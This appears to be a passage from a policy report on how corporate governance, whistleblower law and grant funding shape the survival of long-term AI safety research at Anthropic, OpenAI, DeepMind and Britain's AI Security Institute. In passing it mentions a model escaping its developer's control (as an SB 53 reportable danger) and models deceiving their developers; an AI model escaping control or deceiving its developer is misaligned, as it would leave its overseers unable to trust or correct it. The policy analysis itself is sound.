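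Anthropic's founders can keep control while owning very little. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Companies once used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

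The trust appears to have no direct control over research. Anthropic describes a conventional corporate structure in which the board selects and oversees the leaders, who hire and manage the employees. The trustees can therefore shift compute from product teams to safety teams only by choosing directors who will instruct or replace the chief executive. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, who could at least ask how much compute safety researchers receive.

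The trust also gets advance notice of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of most of the company's shares. Notice of these decisions would not reveal a cut to interpretability research. The trust may have other powers. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Its role in releasing models is also uncertain. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

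A four-to-three majority is also fragile. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. loops urged the trust to fill the seat. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They could judge whether a chief executive was honest, but they would probably need advice on whether a failed interpretability project deserved another year.

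In October 2026 Anthropic committed about 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund for purposes such as donations to charities or payments to people affected by AI, but not for its own safety teams. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety and interpretability research stays in the main company because it also has commercial value. At the offer price of $83, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion, enough to pay for at least 29 years of Anthropic's safety compute at the July rate of less than $600 million a quarter. The company could evidently have reserved a similar amount for long-term safety research, but chose to leave that research dependent on its ordinary budget.

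Founder control doesn't remove all commercial pressure on that budget. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Investors can't vote to move chips away from safety research, but a fall in revenue would give the founders a strong reason to move them. The roughly $117 billion Anthropic expected to keep from the share sales makes this less likely in the near future.

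### What each arrangement controls

Under all three arrangements, executives decide how much staff and compute long-term safety research receives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Who can stop a release | Who sets the safety research budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind within Google | Google | Google | Google's and DeepMind's executives |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Chief executive or the foundation's safety committee | OpenAI's executives |
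| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders' share for three | Executives, with no clear duty to defer to the board | Anthropic's executives |

The foundation and the trust could respond to a cut in the safety budget by replacing directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. But that is the kind of upheaval the research needs protection from. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and using it weakened the Superalignment team. Trustees who remember this may hesitate to start a similar fight over a budget cut.

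### Secure leaders and the research they can cut

The argument for entrenched control is that promises last longer when the people who made them stay. Google DeepMind's experience and some disputed evidence on takeover laws support this argument.

Leaders who are hard to remove can still break their own promises. Altman led OpenAI when it broke its promise to the Superalignment team, and Elon Musk led xAI when its safety team was very small. Protecting either man from investors would not have helped safety research.

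An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a developer has a 40 percent chance of changing hands during a four-year safety program, and new leaders would end the program half the time. The existing leaders, who have to answer to someone, would end it 10 percent of the time. The total risk that the program is ended is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 percent.

Now suppose that special shares reduce the chance of a change of control to 5 percent. If leaders who answer to nobody have a 15 percent chance of ending the program, the total risk falls to about 17 percent. If they have a 30 percent chance of ending it, the total risk rises to 31 percent. The program is safer under entrenched leaders only if their chance of ending it is below about 25 percent.

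The effect on safety research also depends on whose oversight the leaders escape. Safety teams probably lose little when founders can outvote shareholders, who rarely demand more interpretability research. They would lose more if the founders could also ignore a trust or foundation meant to protect the public. Anthropic's structure is better than ordinary founder control in this respect, as long as the trust fills its seats and the founders don't overrule it.

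A trust or foundation could protect research without threatening anyone's job if it had a narrower power, such as a veto over cutting safety research's share of compute below an agreed level. Executives would then have to persuade someone outside management before giving a safety team's chips to a product.

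## Protecting staff and placing research outside the company

A trust can decline to use its powers, and a court may take years to enforce a contract. Researchers are less exposed to a company's upheavals if they can publish, change jobs and report dangers without its consent, or if they work outside the company.

### Letting research outlast its team

Other people can continue a disbanded team's work if they have its results, code and data. When OpenAI's Superalignment team published its experiments on weaker models supervising stronger ones, it also released code, so outsiders could try similar experiments on public models after the team disbanded. Teams rarely publish failed experiments, because researchers get little credit for writing them up and developers may treat them as trade secrets.

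A developer could let its researchers publish after a fixed delay, as universities commonly require when a company sponsors their research. The company might get 60 days to remove details that would help competitors or attackers, but it could not block the paper. Its right to remove details would have to be narrow, unlike the one that let Anthropic redact most of METR's key evidence.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival, and Jan Leike was able to move from OpenAI to Anthropic within a month. English courts enforce those they consider reasonable, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London may have less freedom to move. In both places, confidentiality agreements still cover unpublished results.

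OpenAI used to ask departing employees for a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help if it hadn't. Terms like these can hide why a research program was cut, because the people who know can't say.

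### What California law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no materially false statements about those risks.

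LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reports a violation of these rules to the government is legally protected from retaliation. Employees responsible for dealing with safety incidents can also report a danger when the company has broken no law. But the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and it has to be of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

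| What someone reports | To whom | Protection under California law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer broke its own safety framework | Attorney general | Yes, for any employee |
| A model could escape control and kill more than 50 people | Attorney general | Yes, for employees responsible for safety incidents |
| The same danger, reported by a contractor | Attorney general | Probably not |
| The same danger | A journalist or outside evaluator | Not explicitly |
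| The company ended an interpretability program | Attorney general | Only if ending it broke a law or created a danger of the listed kind |

The omission of outside evaluators is significant because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed he lost his job over his communication with METR. LawAI also notes that the evaluators themselves have no protection from retaliation.

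An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that reporting a concern contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. But the rule might not have helped her, because her concerns probably did not meet the law's threshold for catastrophe.

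The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent because the employee can win damages and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

SB 53 doesn't make it illegal to cut long-term safety research. An employee who told the attorney general that the interpretability team had lost half its chips would, in most cases, be reporting a lawful business decision. A developer could change that by writing a research commitment into its safety framework. If the framework reserved 5 percent of compute for long-term research as part of managing catastrophic risk, breaking that commitment would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish a justification. This would protect the research more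 than OpenAI's 2023 promise did, although a $1 million penalty is small compared with what the company could earn from the chips.

Other states' laws differ. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person. New York and Illinois have also passed their own laws on the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

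Federal protections for private employees mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include AI risks. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, however few casualties it might cause. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. Both would help employees warn about a dangerous model, but canceling a research program rarely poses a specific danger at the time.

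### Long funding and tolerance of failure

Researchers outside AI developers often depend on grants, and the best-known evidence on how to design them comes from medicine. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity. In the period they studied, HHMI funded scientists for five years at a time, usually renewed their funding at least once, and let them change direction. Ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, were shorter and tied to a particular project.

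HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, who might have outperformed their peers under any funder. The study therefore compared 73 of them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. It estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. It then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' work changed.

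HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number in the top 1 percent for citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If HHMI had simply picked people whose careers were taking off, the number of failures should not have increased too. This fits Manso's theory that people explore more when an employer tolerates early failure.

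The comparison can't show which part of the arrangement mattered, because HHMI's grants are also larger and have fewer conditions. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and length by asking American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research. They varied both at random. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes in a grant's design shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

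People may misjudge how they would behave with a real grant. Still, the result suggests that long funding does little for researchers who worry about their next job, and many at small safety nonprofits probably do. Long grants are also rare. The median grant in Myers and Tham's data was $300,000 over three years, and very few lasted longer than six.

Outside funders can be reluctant to keep supporting risky research even when their leadership is stable. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 renewal cycles of NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. Riskier projects were renewed at markedly lower rates on all four of their measures of risk, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. An ambitious safety project that left a developer with a hostile chief executive for a university could therefore still fail its first grant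 review.

### What a short gap in funding does

Even a successful grant renewal can arrive late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people who worked in laboratories with NIH grants. More than 20 percent of the renewed grants had a funding gap of over 30 days. Since all of these projects were eventually renewed, poor research is unlikely to explain any staff losses.

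In laboratories with only one major NIH grant, a funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. Roughly half of these additional people seem to have left the country, and most published less. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, while faculty kept their jobs. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so much of the damage seems to happen quickly.

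Laboratories with several major grants lost no additional staff. A second funder may therefore help a small safety group more than a somewhat longer grant from the first, because it can pay salaries during a gap in funding. Funders could also keep a reserve to cover these gaps, which would cost little if most are short.

A funding gap seems to drive fewer people out of research than an acquisition does, although the studies of each measure different things.

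### Britain's institute and its partners

Britain's AI Security Institute may be the best-funded public body in this field. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its researchers test models before release, and study both alignment and how to control models that may be misaligned. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60 percent.

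The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research at other institutions. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million toward a total of more than £27 million. The money supported 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The UK government said individual grants could reach £1 million, with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

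| Program | Funding | Support from technology companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026 | Access to models before release |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | About £5.6 million from OpenAI, further money from Microsoft and computing credits from Amazon |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million from the government | Up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic |

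The Alignment Project could continue without OpenAI, which supplied about a fifth of its money. The planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, could depend on developers much more, because the developers' credits may be worth twice its government funding. Credits also tie a laboratory to the companies that issue them, whereas it can spend cash on any company's models.

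Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, also advises the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. His knowledge of both is useful, but researchers criticizing OpenAI's decisions might want a reviewer with no role there.

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, a large amount by academic standards. Anthropic spent several times as much on chips, data centers and similar expenses in one quarter of 2026. SB 53 also sets out plans for a public computing cluster in California, preferably at the University of California, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

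### How much independence costs in access

The AI Security Institute sees leading models before release because developers allow it to. Its research agreement with Google DeepMind is a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding. A new chief executive at a developer could end such an arrangement more easily than an internal research program, because there would be no staff to dismiss.

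Outsiders can avoid this dependence by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine in full. On cybersecurity tasks, the AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may differ for other abilities. Open models are further behind the newest internal systems, because developers have their closed models for some time before release.

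A delay of that length seems tolerable for a four-year program developing general methods for reading a model's internal activity, but it matters far more when researchers need to determine whether a particular unreleased model is deceiving its developer. The most exploratory interpretability work may therefore be safer outside the company, if someone pays for the computing. Research that requires altering a developer's own training runs has to stay inside or rely on a strong access agreement.

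An institute with access to several developers would be less exposed to an upheaval at any one of them. Suppose each developer has a 15 percent chance each year of withdrawing access. An institute that depends on one developer then has a 48 percent chance of losing access within four years. The chance of losing all access is 23 percent with two developers and 11 percent with three. These figures assume that the companies decide independently. Competition could make them all more secretive at once, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

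Joint projects with a developer's own researchers might also help, since researchers at acquired companies seemed to benefit from working with the buyer's staff. Governments could require developers to give some access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator that evaluates advanced models. However, auditors and regulators need answers about current models, so a right to audit would not automatically give outside scientists the right to study a model for years.

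### When the funder is in turmoil

A change in leadership can also disrupt government funding for research. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) terminated or froze thousands of grants it had already awarded. This resembled a change of control at a company, but it affected laboratories across the country at once. *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* links a register of the affected grants to 80,976 active awards to examine whether scientists leading their first grant faced a higher risk of disruption. Having several NIH grants would have protected a laboratory well from an ordinary delay, but not from a decision that affected all of them.

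The threat of further changes altered plans even where nobody had canceled a grant. Deng (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that Erin Ingvalson, who studies speech perception at the University of Washington, had paused hiring a postdoctoral researcher while she waited for a funding decision. The government had proposed new rules for awarding grants that spring. Her decision shows the kind of caution Holmstrom proposed looking for, though she is only one researcher.

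Britain's institute has fared better so far. It has operated through at least two changes of prime minister since 2023, and its latest funding increase came under a new government. Its leadership has also changed, from an interim director to de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November 2026. The government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, but alignment remains one of its research areas.

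A safety program outside the developers would be best protected if its funders were unlikely to stop paying at the same time, such as a government and a charity in different countries. It would also need several months of salaries in reserve, because staff may take other jobs if a grant arrives late.
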